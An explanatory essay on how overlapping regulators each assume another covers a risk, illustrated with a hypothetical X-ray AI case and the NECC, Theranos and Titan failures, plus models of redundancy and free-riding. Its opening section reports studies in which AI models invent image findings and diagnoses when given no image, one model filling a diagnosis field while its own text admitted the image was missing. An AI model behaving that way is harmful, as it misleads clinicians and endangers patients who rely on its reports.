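# When overlapping oversight regimes each assume the other covers a risk

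## How oversight regimes overlap and how a risk falls between them

Several regulators, auditors, certifiers or internal teams often oversee the same company or product. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) counts fifteen federal agencies involved in American food safety and five in American financial regulation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) describes five bodies of European Union law that can apply to medical AI at the same time. A familiar problem with such overlap is that some things are checked several times. A risk can also go unchecked because each overseer believes another is dealing with it, and this problem is harder to see.

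An *oversight regime* is a set of rules and whoever checks compliance with them, whether a regulator, an auditor, a certifier or a team inside the company. Regimes *overlap* when two or more of them have the power or duty to check the same risk.

### A scan that never arrived

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys software that reads chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report. The firm that sells the software rents the underlying AI model from a large developer. The model is general-purpose and handles text and images of every kind. A medical device assessor has approved the software, and a separate supervisor oversees the model's developer. One night the link to the hospital's image archive fails, and for some hours the software receives each patient's age, sex and symptoms but no X-ray. It raises no error and drafts full reports, including findings, and a tired doctor signs several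 of them.

Afterwards the hospital asks who should have tested whether the model detects that it has no image. The device assessor had run the software on thousands of real scans and measured how often it was right. The assessor thought detecting a missing image was a basic property of the model, and so a matter for the model's supervisor. The supervisor had read the developer's safety documents carefully, but thought the device assessor was responsible for medical uses such as reading X-rays. Each had the power to run the test, which would have taken an afternoon, but neither did.

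Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) documented this failure in *Mirage* by asking the leading models of the time questions about images without supplying the images. Across twenty categories, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. A failed upload is enough to trigger this behaviour. The assessor's accuracy testing might well have missed it, since the models in the study kept some 70 to 80% of their benchmark accuracy without images by relying on the wording of the questions.

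Later models differ considerably. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) gave three of them a short description of a patient and no image, in 36 combinations of patient and image type. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses in all 36, Claude Opus 4.7 in six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never. Damaged scans cause a related problem. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took cases that the medical model MedGemma had initially got right and degraded the images until the model was confidently correct no more often than a program that always gives the same answer. MedGemma still committed to an answer in 16 to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage.

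The split between the two overseers is realistic too. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the high-risk systems that firms build on them. The Act requires the model's developer to give the device firm documentation, but Khan and Saeed point out that the firm may have no contractual means of getting it. The developer can also retrain the model and so change its clinical behaviour without the hospital doing anything. According to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, a review of gaps in the standards, the usual risk-management requirements for devices may not fully cover failures peculiar to AI, so the device assessor's checklist may miss them.

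### Four ways to miss the same test

The failure at the hospital was a case of *assumed coverage*, in which a risk goes unchecked because each regime assumes another is checking it. Three other kinds of failure would have looked the same to the patients but need different remedies.

Suppose the device assessor had power only over code the firm wrote itself, and the supervisor only over models above a certain size, which this one did not reach. Then nobody could have demanded the test. This is a *legal gap*, a risk that goes unchecked because no regime has the power to check it. Coordination between the two offices cannot close it, so the law has to change. Legal gaps can exist even where regimes overlap heavily. Freeman and Rossi report that critics of American financial regulation before the 2010 reforms called it both duplicative and woefully inadequate. Several regulators had authority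 over the same institution, while certain non-bank firms had no regulator.

Or suppose the assessor did run the test, but badly. The assessor withheld the scan, read the software's written explanation, which mentioned that no image was attached, and recorded a pass. But the hospital's records system takes its diagnosis from a separate data field, and that field contained a disease. Vohra found this mismatch in Claude Opus 4.7. With the patient description that affected the model most, it invented a diagnosis in 94 of 100 runs, and in 62 of those it filled in the diagnosis field even though its prose acknowledged the missing image. Fixing this requires a better test, and reminding the assessor who was responsible for testing would not help.

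Finally, the device regulator might have considered the missing-scan failure, known that nobody else tested for it, and chosen not to address it because a radiologist reviews every draft. That may be a poor decision, since tired doctors may sign faulty drafts. But an official made it for a reason that others can dispute, whereas under assumed coverage nobody decided to leave the risk unaddressed.

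An investigator who knows only that no adequate test exists cannot tell which of these four happened, and has to ask each body what it had the power to do, what it did, and what it thought the other was doing. Only assumed coverage results from mistaken beliefs about the other body. It is probably the easiest of the four to fix once somebody notices it, because the necessary powers already exist.

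A regime can also have good reason to accept another's finding in place of its own check, which is called *reliance*. If the supervisor had tested the model without images and written up the result, the device assessor could sensibly have used it. Assumed coverage resembles reliance, except that nobody has made the finding.

Having both bodies test everything would be a clumsy solution. If each had tested the software on the same public collection of X-rays and counted the right answers, the software would have passed both times. The second test would have been a *duplicate check*, which repeats the question, method and evidence of another check and so adds little. The hospital lacked an *owner* for the risk, meaning the one body that is accountable if nobody checks it, regardless of who carries out the checks.

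### Why lawmakers create overlap

Legislatures often fail to name a single owner for a risk, which is odd if having one is so plainly useful. Freeman and Rossi collect several explanations from political science and law, and accept that reasonable people will disagree about how much each explains.

Much overlap is an accident of piecemeal lawmaking. Legislatures pass statutes over decades, each adding to the powers granted by earlier ones, and nobody can foresee how they will interact. Court rulings also create overlap. In 2007 the US Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act as authorising the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases. That gave the EPA a role in regulating vehicle emissions alongside the highway-safety agency, which already regulated fuel economy. Freeman and Rossi write that the resulting regime may be "something no one would vote for again", even though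 legislators voted for each of its parts.

Vehicle rules also show how overlap can result from compromise. In a bargaining model that Freeman and Rossi adapt from earlier work, the House, the Senate and the President each want a different balance between environmental stringency and protection for established firms. If they give authority to the EPA alone, the outcome lies outside the range that all three would accept. If they give it to the highway-safety agency alone, only the Senate prefers the result. Creating a new agency is expensive. If they give authority to both existing agencies, the two have to settle somewhere between their own positions, which can leave the House, the Senate and the President all better off than with no law. The model does not guarantee that the agencies will settle at such a point.

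Members of Congress also have self-interested reasons to divide responsibility among agencies. Congressional committees want work for the agencies they oversee. In 2009 the chair of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that the Department of Agriculture, rather than the EPA, certify farm emissions credits under a climate bill. When agencies share responsibility, members can also claim credit for popular decisions and blame agencies they do not oversee for unpopular ones.

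Some overlap, though, is deliberate, so that one agency can catch what another misses. Freeman and Rossi imagine a Coast Guard inspection finding a fault on an offshore rig after the bureau in charge of drilling has neglected to enforce its safety standards. The two agencies need not have the same powers. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce American competition law, but the department pursues criminal penalties and triple damages, while the commission tends to seek orders governing future conduct.

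Overlap works as insurance only if each agency inspects more or less as though the other did not exist. If the Coast Guard and the bureau each count on the other to inspect, there may be no inspection at all. Freeman and Rossi note the argument that abdication is the most common result when agencies hold duplicate powers. They themselves think that overlap helps only sometimes, and that agencies should usually try to coordinate better before anyone merges them.

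None of these routes to overlap includes a step where someone lists the risks and assigns responsibility for each. How an overlap arose still affects how hard it is to fix. Lawmakers may welcome an effort to fix an accidental overlap, but they will resist one that takes influence away from their committee or makes it easier to see whom to blame.

### When regulators wait and when they race

The law professor William Buzbee is pessimistic about what regulators do when their authority overlaps. In his account of the "regulatory commons", the opportunity to regulate is a shared resource that nobody takes up. In the usual tragedy of the commons, by contrast, many users ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, by taking too much.

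The argument starts with a harm that many regulators could act on, but none has primary authority or a jurisdiction that matches the harm's causes and effects. People who want action are therefore unsure where to turn, and they divide their demands among the regulators. In a hypothetical case, twelve hospitals notice the missing-scan failure. Five write to the device regulator, four to the model's supervisor and three to the data-protection authority. Twelve complaints to one office might have started an inquiry, but each office sees only a few and concludes that the problem is minor.

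Even a regulator that is tempted to act has reasons not to. It cannot control the other regulators, whose measures may make its own rule ineffective, and it is unlikely to get clear credit. Doing nothing is safe, because the public is unlikely to blame any one regulator for the problem when none has the lead role. Buzbee adds that this fragmentation strengthens a general preference for the status quo. The neglect can end when a crisis focuses public attention and brings sudden, sometimes stringent regulation. Buzbee uses this point to reconcile the theory with the common complaint that governments regulate too much.

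In a regulatory commons, each regulator may know that nobody is acting. The theory therefore does not quite describe assumed coverage, in which a regulator falsely believes that another covers the risk. But it helps explain why that belief survives, because a regulator that expects neither credit for looking nor blame for not looking has little reason to ask the other regulator.

A recent American example has some of the same features. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, accepts that several agencies may rightly share a field. But GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists thirteen agencies whose work against consumer scams overlaps. They have no national strategy and don't collaborate on collecting data about how common scams are. GAO wants the Federal Bureau of Investigation to lead this shared work, which is not being done.

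Companies tend to complain of the opposite problem, which is having several agencies oversee the same topic. In *Regulatory fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) used the text of the Federal Register, the US government's official daily publication, to study this overlap. They treat it as a burden on firms distinct from the cost of complying with any particular rule. Theory can explain too many rules as well as too few. In *Overzealous Rule Makers*, the economists Barbieri and Konrad (2021) modelled authorities with overlapping powers and found that they may race to regulate, even at very high cost to themselves.

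In line with Buzbee, they start from the idea that making rules is costly, so each authority is tempted to let the other go first, a form of free-riding. The temptation disappears when the authorities want very different rules, because each then fears that the other will move first and impose a rule it dislikes.

A simplified version of the choice shows why. Let *b* be what an authority gains from having its own rule in place of the status quo, *c* the cost of making that rule, *v* the value to it of the other authority's rule, and *p* the chance that the other will act if it waits. Acting yields *b* − *c*. Waiting yields *p* × *v* on average. The authority therefore acts when

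*b* − *c* > *p* × *v*.

Suppose *b* is 10, *c* is 6 and *p* is one half. If both authorities want the same rule, *v* is also 10, and waiting (worth 5) is better than acting (worth 4). If this authority thinks the other's rule would do as much harm as its own would do good, *v* is −10, and acting (still worth 4) is much better than waiting (worth −5). In that second case, the authority would act even if the cost rose to 12, more than its rule is worth, because a certain loss of 2 is better than an expected loss of 5. In *Regulatory Thickets*, Barbieri and Konrad's short account of the model, authorities with extreme aims are the most likely to act. Moderates hold back because they have less to fear from another authority acting first.

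An authority therefore waits for the other to act if it would be content with what the other did. It races to act first if it would be badly off under the other's rule and moving first would shut the other out. In Buzbee's setting, a regulator that acts first cannot stop the others from undercutting it, so it gains little by being early.

Authorities compete over rules, however, and usually not over checks. The device assessor in the invented case might fight the model's supervisor for years over what the law should require of software that reads X-rays, yet still be glad to learn that the supervisor had run the missing-scan test, since that would save the assessor an afternoon's work. If this is right, two authorities can impose competing requirements on a product while each leaves the same test to the other. This is an inference from the two theories and is not tested in either. It would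 fail where one body's result binds the other, because an authority that feared the likely result would then have a reason to run its own test first.

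## Listing who checks what and finding the risks nobody checks

An organisation can ask its overseers what they check and what they leave to each other before a failure like the missing scan occurs. It can record the answers in a *coverage table*, which has a row for each risk and a column for each regime. Each cell describes what that regime does about that risk. Drawing up the table takes little skill, but the organisation may need to be very persistent to get accurate entries.

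### How to fill in the table

The rows should name harms, such as "a patient receives an injection contaminated with mould", rather than legal categories, such as "breach of manufacturing standards". Statutes sort activities into categories, and regulators tend to miss risks at the boundary between two categories. A list drawn from a manufacturing statute and a pharmacy statute would have two rows with a regulator against each, but it would not show that a firm had been missed because each regulator thought it belonged in the other's row. Each row should also be narrow enough for one test to settle it. "The software is unsafe" is too broad, while "the software reports findings from a scan it never received" is about right.

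For each regime, the compiler then records five things:

1. **Power to act:** the provision that lets the regime demand a test or stop the product, and whether anyone disputes it.
2. **Duty to act:** whether the regime must check, or merely may. Many regulators can inspect a firm for years without being obliged to.
3. **The test actually performed:** what the checker looked at, and what result would have counted as a failure. "Visited the site" is not enough.
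4. **The evidence it produced:** the report or laboratory result, and who has a copy.
5. **The date:** a pass from before a firm doubled in size is weak evidence about the firm today.

An empty cell in the table doesn't show whether a regulator left the risk uncovered on purpose or assumed that someone else covers it. So the compiler asks each regulator who it thinks covers the risks in its empty cells, and why. The regulators should answer separately, because an official who learns that another office is relying on theirs may change their answer.

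The compiler then compares the answers. If the device assessor names the model's supervisor as the one who checks for the harm, and the supervisor can produce a good, dated test, the assessor's reliance is reasonable. If the supervisor names the assessor, or has never heard of the problem, the compiler has found assumed coverage. The compiler may instead find a legal gap or a deliberate decision to leave the harm untested. If the decision was deliberate, the table should give the responsible official's name and reason.

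### The New England Compounding Center

Compounding is the mixing of a drug to suit an individual patient, such as someone allergic to an ingredient in the standard product. The New England Compounding Center (NECC), a pharmacy in Framingham, Massachusetts, compounded drugs on an industrial scale. In 2012 it shipped 17,676 doses of a steroid injection from three suspect lots to customers in 23 states. The injections caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. By 9 November 2012 the outbreak had killed 32 people and sickened 438, according to *The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2012), a memo by the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. GAO's *Drug Compounding* (July 2013) put the deaths at over 60.

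The two regimes that mattered most were the state boards, which oversee pharmacies, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees drug manufacturers. The House staff obtained documents from the FDA and the Massachusetts pharmacy board. Together with GAO's report, these are enough to fill in most of a row for the risk "a patient receives a contaminated injection from NECC", as things stood just before the outbreak.

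| | FDA | Massachusetts pharmacy board |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | Could enter a pharmacy and seize contaminated drugs; access to records limited and disputed | Could suspend or revoke the licence, but not impose fines |
| Duty to act | No routine inspections of pharmacies; responded to complaints | Oversight of the pharmacies it licensed |
| Test performed | Laboratory tests on vials of steroid | Outside audit, then an inspection of the enlarged premises |
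| Evidence | Bacteria in four of 14 vials | Audit found serious gaps, then improvement; inspection satisfactory |
| Date | December 2002 | 2006; May 2011 |
| Whom it believed was covering the risk | The state, after a joint meeting in February 2003 | Not recorded |

The FDA's most recent sterility tests were almost ten years old. Inspectors from both bodies had first gone to NECC together in April 2002, after patients fell ill following steroid injections. The owner, Barry Cadden, cooperated on the first day. On the second he refused to hand over more records and challenged the FDA's authority to be there. The inspectors returned that October because two patients in Rochester, New York, had developed meningitis-like symptoms after injections of methylprednisolone acetate, the same steroid that caused the 2012 outbreak.

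In February 2003 the two agencies met to agree on a strategy. They decided that NECC was a compounder, not a manufacturer, and that the state was better placed to act against it. The FDA warned of "the potential for serious public health consequences" if the firm's practices did not improve. The FDA's lead investigator and her supervisor went further and recommended stopping production until NECC could show that it made its products dependably, and going to court if the state would not act.

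The board took until September 2004 to propose a formal reprimand and three years' probation. NECC's lawyer replied that a reprimand could be fatal to the business, which held licences in 42 other states. In January 2006 the board settled for one year's probation, suspended on condition that an outside firm audited the pharmacy. The auditors reported "numerous significant gaps" that month. By April they saw significant improvement but still wanted a redesign of the room where NECC made its sterile drugs. Cadden agreed to improve the ventilation, and the board declared the terms met but apparently never sent the audit to the FDA.

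The FDA issued a warning letter in December 2006. Much of it came from an inspection 27 months earlier, prompted by a dye. The letter dealt mainly with copying approved drugs, marketing, invalid prescriptions and the repackaging of a cancer drug. Cadden disputed it within weeks. The FDA replied in October 2008, promising to check his assurances at a future inspection, but did not inspect again until the outbreak.

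The FDA and the Massachusetts board stopped passing information to each other. In May 2011 FDA offices exchanged emails about Colorado's complaint that NECC was supplying hospitals there illegally, but apparently did not tell the board. In July 2012 a Colorado inspector sent a report to the board's director, who forwarded it to colleagues but ordered no investigation. Tennessee confirmed the first case of meningitis that September.

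#### How much was assumed coverage?

The FDA said its legal powers were unclear, and GAO largely agreed. One federal appeals court had struck down the 1997 law's entire section on compounding, and another had upheld most of it, so the FDA's authority varied across the country. Of the 25 warrants the agency needed to enter premises between 2002 and 2012, across every kind of product it regulates, 11 were for compounders. GAO also found no consensus on whether a firm that compounds in bulk and sells across state lines is a pharmacy or a manufacturer. RAPS (2013), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that Republicans on the House committee disagreed with the FDA. They held that it already had all the authority it needed, even if using it would have been harder than regulators liked.

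The documents support something in between. Limits on access to records hindered the April 2002 inspection. But in 2003 FDA officials discussed seizing a contaminated lot under existing law, so they evidently thought they could act against a bad product. Legal doubt doesn't explain the 22 months they took to answer a letter, or the conduct of the Massachusetts board, which could have revoked the licence.

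The assumption that another agency had the risk covered was probably a contributing cause, not the main one. In 2003 the FDA had good reason to rely on the state, whose officials had just agreed to summon Cadden before the board. That reliance became an assumption as the years passed and neither agency told the other what it was finding. But both agencies knew of contamination and could have done more about it, so this was largely a failure of enforcement.

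GAO found another, clearer case among compounders that had voluntarily registered with the FDA as manufacturers. Officials of the national association of pharmacy boards said that states did not oversee these firms' compounding because they assumed the FDA did. The FDA did not routinely inspect the firms, because registration alone did not trigger an inspection. Ten of the 31 high-risk compounders it visited in 2013 were registered as manufacturers.

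Congress responded in November 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act. Its compounding provisions removed the advertising restrictions that had split the courts and created a category of "outsourcing facility", which may make sterile drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions if it registers with the FDA, follows manufacturing standards and accepts federal inspection. Registration is voluntary. A pharmacy that does not register stays mainly under its state board, and someone still has to notice if it starts operating like a manufacturer. *Congressional checkup on compounded drugs shows more to do* (Serebrov, 2018) reports that a House subcommittee was still examining how the FDA was carrying out the law in January 2018.

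### Theranos and laboratory-developed tests

Theranos, a California company, sold blood tests that it said needed only a few drops from a fingertip. Two federal regimes applied. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees clinical laboratories under a 1988 law. Its inspectors, or state inspectors acting for it, check staff qualifications, quality control and the laboratory's own evidence that its tests measure accurately. They normally visit every two years, by which time the tests are already in use. The FDA reviews medical devices before sale, and also checks whether a result means what the maker claims it means for a patient.

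The *laboratory-developed test*, which a single laboratory designs and uses in-house, falls between the two. The FDA had long maintained that such tests were devices, but its policy was generally not to enforce the device rules against them. Theranos offered most of its fingertip tests as laboratory-developed tests.

In a row for "a patient gets a wrong result from a new kind of blood analyser", the FDA's cell would have read "power claimed, no test, by choice". The laboratory regulator's cell would have looked reassuring even though a state inspector had not seen the new analysers. *Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed Theranos, describes how the inspector came in December 2013 and saw a room of ordinary commercial machines, while Theranos kept its own analysers in another room. Someone filling in the table would have caught this only by insisting on the third entry,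 the test actually performed, and asking which machines the inspector had examined.

The two agencies had already communicated about Theranos in 2012. According to Carreyrou, an army officer questioned whether the company could avoid FDA review, and the FDA passed the question to CMS. CMS sent an inspector without notice, and no enforcement followed.

In 2015 the FDA and CMS both increased their scrutiny, but they examined different things. FDA inspectors examined the company's quality system and its tiny blood-collection tube, which they called an uncleared medical device. CMS inspected the California laboratory that autumn and reported in January 2016 that the laboratory's practices put patients in immediate jeopardy. In July 2016 CMS moved to revoke the laboratory's certificate.

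Theranos is a weak example of assumed coverage because the FDA had stayed out as a matter of policy and the company hid the relevant machines from inspectors. But the FDA's policy was easier to defend for anyone who believed that laboratory inspections did the FDA's job. In January 2024, the FDA and CMS jointly rejected that belief, stating that CMS did not have the expertise to establish that tests work.

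In May 2024, the FDA issued a rule to phase out its lenient policy on laboratory-developed tests over four years. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, holding that these tests are professional services, not devices. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA removed the rule's wording from its regulations. CMS still inspects the laboratories, the FDA still regulates collection tubes and the test kits that manufacturers sell, and New York State reviews many tests itself. But the ruling left no general federal requirement that anyone confirm a laboratory-developed test is clinically meaningful before patients receive it. The FDA had previously chosen not to enforce such a requirement, and under the court's reading it has no authority to do so.

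### The Titan complaint

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, built the submersible Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. On 18 June 2023 its carbon-fibre hull collapsed, killing all five people aboard. More than five years earlier, OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, had inspected Titan's first hull, objected to the company's plans and lost his job.

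On 6 February 2018 Lochridge complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces a law that forbids employers to punish seafarers for raising safety concerns. He wrote that the manufacturer had certified Titan's window to only 1,000 metres, while OceanGate planned to take the vessel to 4,000 metres with passengers who did not know of his concerns. OSHA had to decide whether the company had retaliated against him, while the safety of the vessel was a matter for the Coast Guard.

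An OSHA investigator emailed the complaint to a Coast Guard officer on 26 February, according to correspondence in the U.S. Coast Guard's *OSHA Emails and Attachments*. On 7 March the investigator told Lochridge, "The US Coast Guard has also been notified of your complaint." But forensic examiners later established that the email never reached the officer, who no longer handled such complaints anyway, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). The officer did receive other emails from OSHA and forwarded them.

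Nothing else made up for the lost email. Lochridge did not approach the Coast Guard himself. Both sides sent OSHA their evidence, but its investigator had a large backlog and never began investigating. OceanGate sued Lochridge, and he withdrew the complaint in December 2018. The following August, OSHA sent the Coast Guard two lists of cases. One showed the OceanGate complaint as open and the other as settled, and the Coast Guard took no action. The belief that the handover had worked persisted, and the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower* still reported that OSHA passed the concerns to the Coast Guard in February 2018.

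OSHA mistakenly thought the Coast Guard knew about the complaint, but the Coast Guard had never heard of it. A coverage table would have worked well here, because asking the Coast Guard what it was doing about Titan's hull would have revealed the mistake within days.

The timing of the lost email mattered because OceanGate was testing Titan at Everett, Washington, from 6 February to 9 April 2018, in waters where the Coast Guard had jurisdiction. The investigators called it a missed opportunity, and thought that early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its *Titanic* plans. That is plausible but far from certain. OceanGate withdrew the 2018 hull after finding a crack in it in 2019, and it was a later hull that collapsed. The investigators mainly blamed the company's engineering, testing and maintenance.

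They also found weaknesses in the law, as did *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. International standards for submersibles were voluntary, and the Coast Guard's own guidance dated from 1993. The Coast Guard's safety manual wrongly treated submersibles with six or fewer paying passengers as exempt from inspection, although American regulations already required a certificate for a submersible carrying even one. The Coast Guard would have had grounds to ask questions in 2018 if it had known of the complaint.

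OSHA now sends these complaints to a shared Coast Guard mailbox that duty staff monitor. The investigators also recommended a written agreement between the agencies on how to share evidence and what to do when the Coast Guard must step in during an OSHA case. OSHA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1983) with the Coast Guard concerns seafarers aboard vessels that the Coast Guard inspects and certifies, and the Coast Guard had never certified Titan. In July 2026, one Coast Guard sector and one OSHA office signed a regional *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) on maritime workers' safety, but the investigators had recommended a national agreement.

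### Warning signs and blind spots

In all three cases, one agency handed a concern to another and did not make sure the other acted on it. The FDA left NECC to Massachusetts and passed the army officer's query about Theranos to CMS, and OSHA emailed the Coast Guard. A table should therefore show a referral as an empty cell until the receiving body confirms it has the matter and reports what it found.

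Each company also used the boundary between legal categories to its advantage. Cadden told the FDA that NECC was a pharmacy and so exempt from manufacturing standards. Theranos relied on the lenient treatment of laboratory-developed tests. OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists" to avoid the rules for passenger vessels. When a firm argues that it belongs under lighter oversight, the compiler should check which harms the stricter regime would have tested for.

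The checks that did take place were often too narrow to catch the harm. An inspector who visits a pharmacy about a dye may learn little about the sterility of its steroids, and an investigator who asks whether a company sacked someone unlawfully does not have to ask whether the hull of its vessel is strong enough. These signs can help a compiler decide which rows to examine first, but they do not prove that anything is wrong. All three cases are famous because they ended badly, and overlaps with the same features may well have done no harm elsewhere.

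A table drawn up afterwards also looks more useful than it would have been at the time, because everyone now knows which harm to list. In 2012, NECC's row would have been one of hundreds. Even a complete and accurate row doesn't ensure that a regulator will act, as the Massachusetts board showed, and an entry may be false if the company has misled the inspector.

Filling in the cells carefully won't reveal a risk that nobody has listed. Complaints, near misses and the objections of departing staff are good sources of new rows. Lochridge's letter, for example, named the vessel, the part and the depth. Naming a default owner in advance at least makes clear who was responsible for looking for any risks that remain unlisted.

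## Working out how much protection a second check adds

A coverage table also shows where two regimes test for the same harm. The organisation then has to decide whether the second test is worth paying for. In principle, the second test's value is the number of faults that get past the first, multiplied by the share of those it would catch and the damage each would have done. That share is hard to find. If two checkers each catch nine faults in ten, it can be anything from nine-tenths down to zero. Sometimes adding a checker even lets more faults through.

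### Independent checks and shared mistakes

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government against reformers who wanted every unit to have its own job, with no overlap. He argued that such an organisation works only if every unit is perfectly reliable. Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had proposed in 1956 getting reliable results from unreliable vacuum tubes by giving several identical machines the same data and accepting the majority's answer. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, Landau wrote that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability".

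Suppose each of two checks misses a given fault 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Both then miss it 10% of 10% of the time, which is 1%. A third such check lowers this to 0.1%. Each new check costs about as much as the last one and removes nine-tenths of the remaining misses.

However, the misses are often related. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how aviation regulators reason about backup systems, gives examples. In 1996 the guidance computer on the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down because its software had produced a number too large for it to handle. An identical backup took over and shut down for the same reason milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up. On one flight of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, several engines failed because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the rings that prevent leaks. Both failures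 had a *common cause*, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once.

Suppose a fifth of each check's misses have a common cause, such as an error in a company document that both checkers rely on. Each check then misses 2% of faults for the shared reason and 8% for reasons of its own. To a close approximation, the chance that both miss a fault is

0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or 2.64%.

The second check now stops about three-quarters of what the first let through, compared with nine-tenths if the two were independent. A third check adds little, because it cannot catch the 2% that all the checks miss.

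| Share of each check's misses that are common to all | Missed by two checks | Missed by three checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.81% | 1.07% |
| A fifth | 2.64% | 2.05% |
| A half | 5.25% | 5.01% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Jones (2025) of NASA argues in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that no number of backups can push the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. Jones estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little protection. The one-tenth estimate is for hardware, and two regulators who read the same company file may well have a much larger share of their misses in common.

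Engineers try to reduce common causes of failure by making the backup different from the original. They may have a separate team design it, or have it use different inputs. US Navy navigators, for example, fix a ship's position both by satellite and from bearings on landmarks. According to Downer, experiments suggest that varied designs are safer than identical copies but less safe than fully independent ones would be. Designers with similar training who receive the same specification tend to make similar choices. They also tend to agree about what counts as normal conditions. If separate teams all build engines to withstand four-pound birds, a 20-pound swan will strain any of those engines.

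### When extra guards make a site less safe

Common causes limit what a second check can add, but they don't make it harmful. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) makes the stronger claim that adding people can reduce safety. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan described three ways this could backfire.

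Sagan's first worry was *common-mode error*, in which an added part creates a new way for the whole system to fail. Downer illustrates it with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8%: 2% from explosions and 0.8% from both engines failing without exploding. With four engines, it is nearly 4%, almost all of it from explosions. Boeing used this kind of argument, with very different probabilities, to defend giving its 777 two engines. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the exploding engine is a guard secretly helping the attackers, and a larger force is more likely to include one.

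*Social shirking* occurs when people put in less effort because they expect others to do the work. *Overcompensation* occurs when people feel safer and take more risks. Downer suggests that something like overcompensation contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA had long known of problems with the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, but every seal had a backup, and no failure had ever breached both. A regulator might similarly approve a product on little evidence because another body will review it later.

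Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but questioned how strongly. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried reductions of 15% and 5% of the current level for each extra guard. The table shows the effectiveness of the whole force under each assumption.

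| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15% per extra guard (Bunn) | Each loses 5% per extra guard (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A small change in the assumption determines whether adding a sixth guard is disastrous or merely wastes money. Bunn thought Sagan's version less plausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't believe that individual guards become useless after the first handful. Larger numbers can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a serious attack because they expected to lose, and they might stay if they had enough colleagues to win. A site with more guards can also require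 two people to be present for any critical task, which makes a traitor less dangerous.

Neither Sagan nor Bunn had data on how the size of real guard forces affects their effectiveness. Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, and wanted people independent of the guards to design the exercises.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to test Sagan's three mechanisms: common-mode error, shirking and overcompensation. The simulation starts with eight guards where ten are needed, and managers hire more whenever security seems too low. When the managers' capacity to supervise guards stays fixed, infiltrators slip in among the recruits, and security rises for a while and then falls. Neither shirking nor overcompensation causes a fall on its own. Shirking does waste guards and make infiltration worse, and overcompensation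 uses up the safety margin because managers open more risky facilities whenever security looks good. Ghaffarzadegan concludes that the simulation supports Sagan on common-mode error and shirking.

The result on shirking follows largely from one assumption. In Ghaffarzadegan's equations, a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, however many guards there are, so hiring enough guards can always make up for the shirking. Roughly 17 shirking guards do the work of ten attentive ones. In Sagan's illustration, individual effectiveness can fall to zero, so hiring more guards eventually reduces protection. We cannot tell from the simulation which assumption is nearer the truth. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

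Infiltration matters less for a regulator's checks than for armed guards, although an inspector could conceivably carry contamination into a sterile room. Shirking matters more, and how much to expect depends on what a checker gains by being careful.

### A model of free-riding

Social shirking means that checkers free-ride on one another's work. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modelled a team of *n* people who each look independently for the same fault. Let *q* be the chance that the fault exists, *m* the chance that a particular checker misses it, and *B* the penalty that every checker faces if they all miss it. Checking also takes each person effort *c*(*m*), which rises more and more steeply as *m* falls. Cheng assumes that missing everything takes no effort and that never missing anything would take infinite effort.

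Each checker chooses *m* to make the following total as small as possible:

*q* × *M* × *m* × *B* + *c*(*m*),

where *M* is the chance that all the other checkers miss the fault. The first term is the expected penalty and the second is the cost of care. At the best choice of *m*, a little more care would cost exactly as much as it saved in expected penalties. This is the first-order condition:

*q* × *M* × *B* = −*c*′(*m*).

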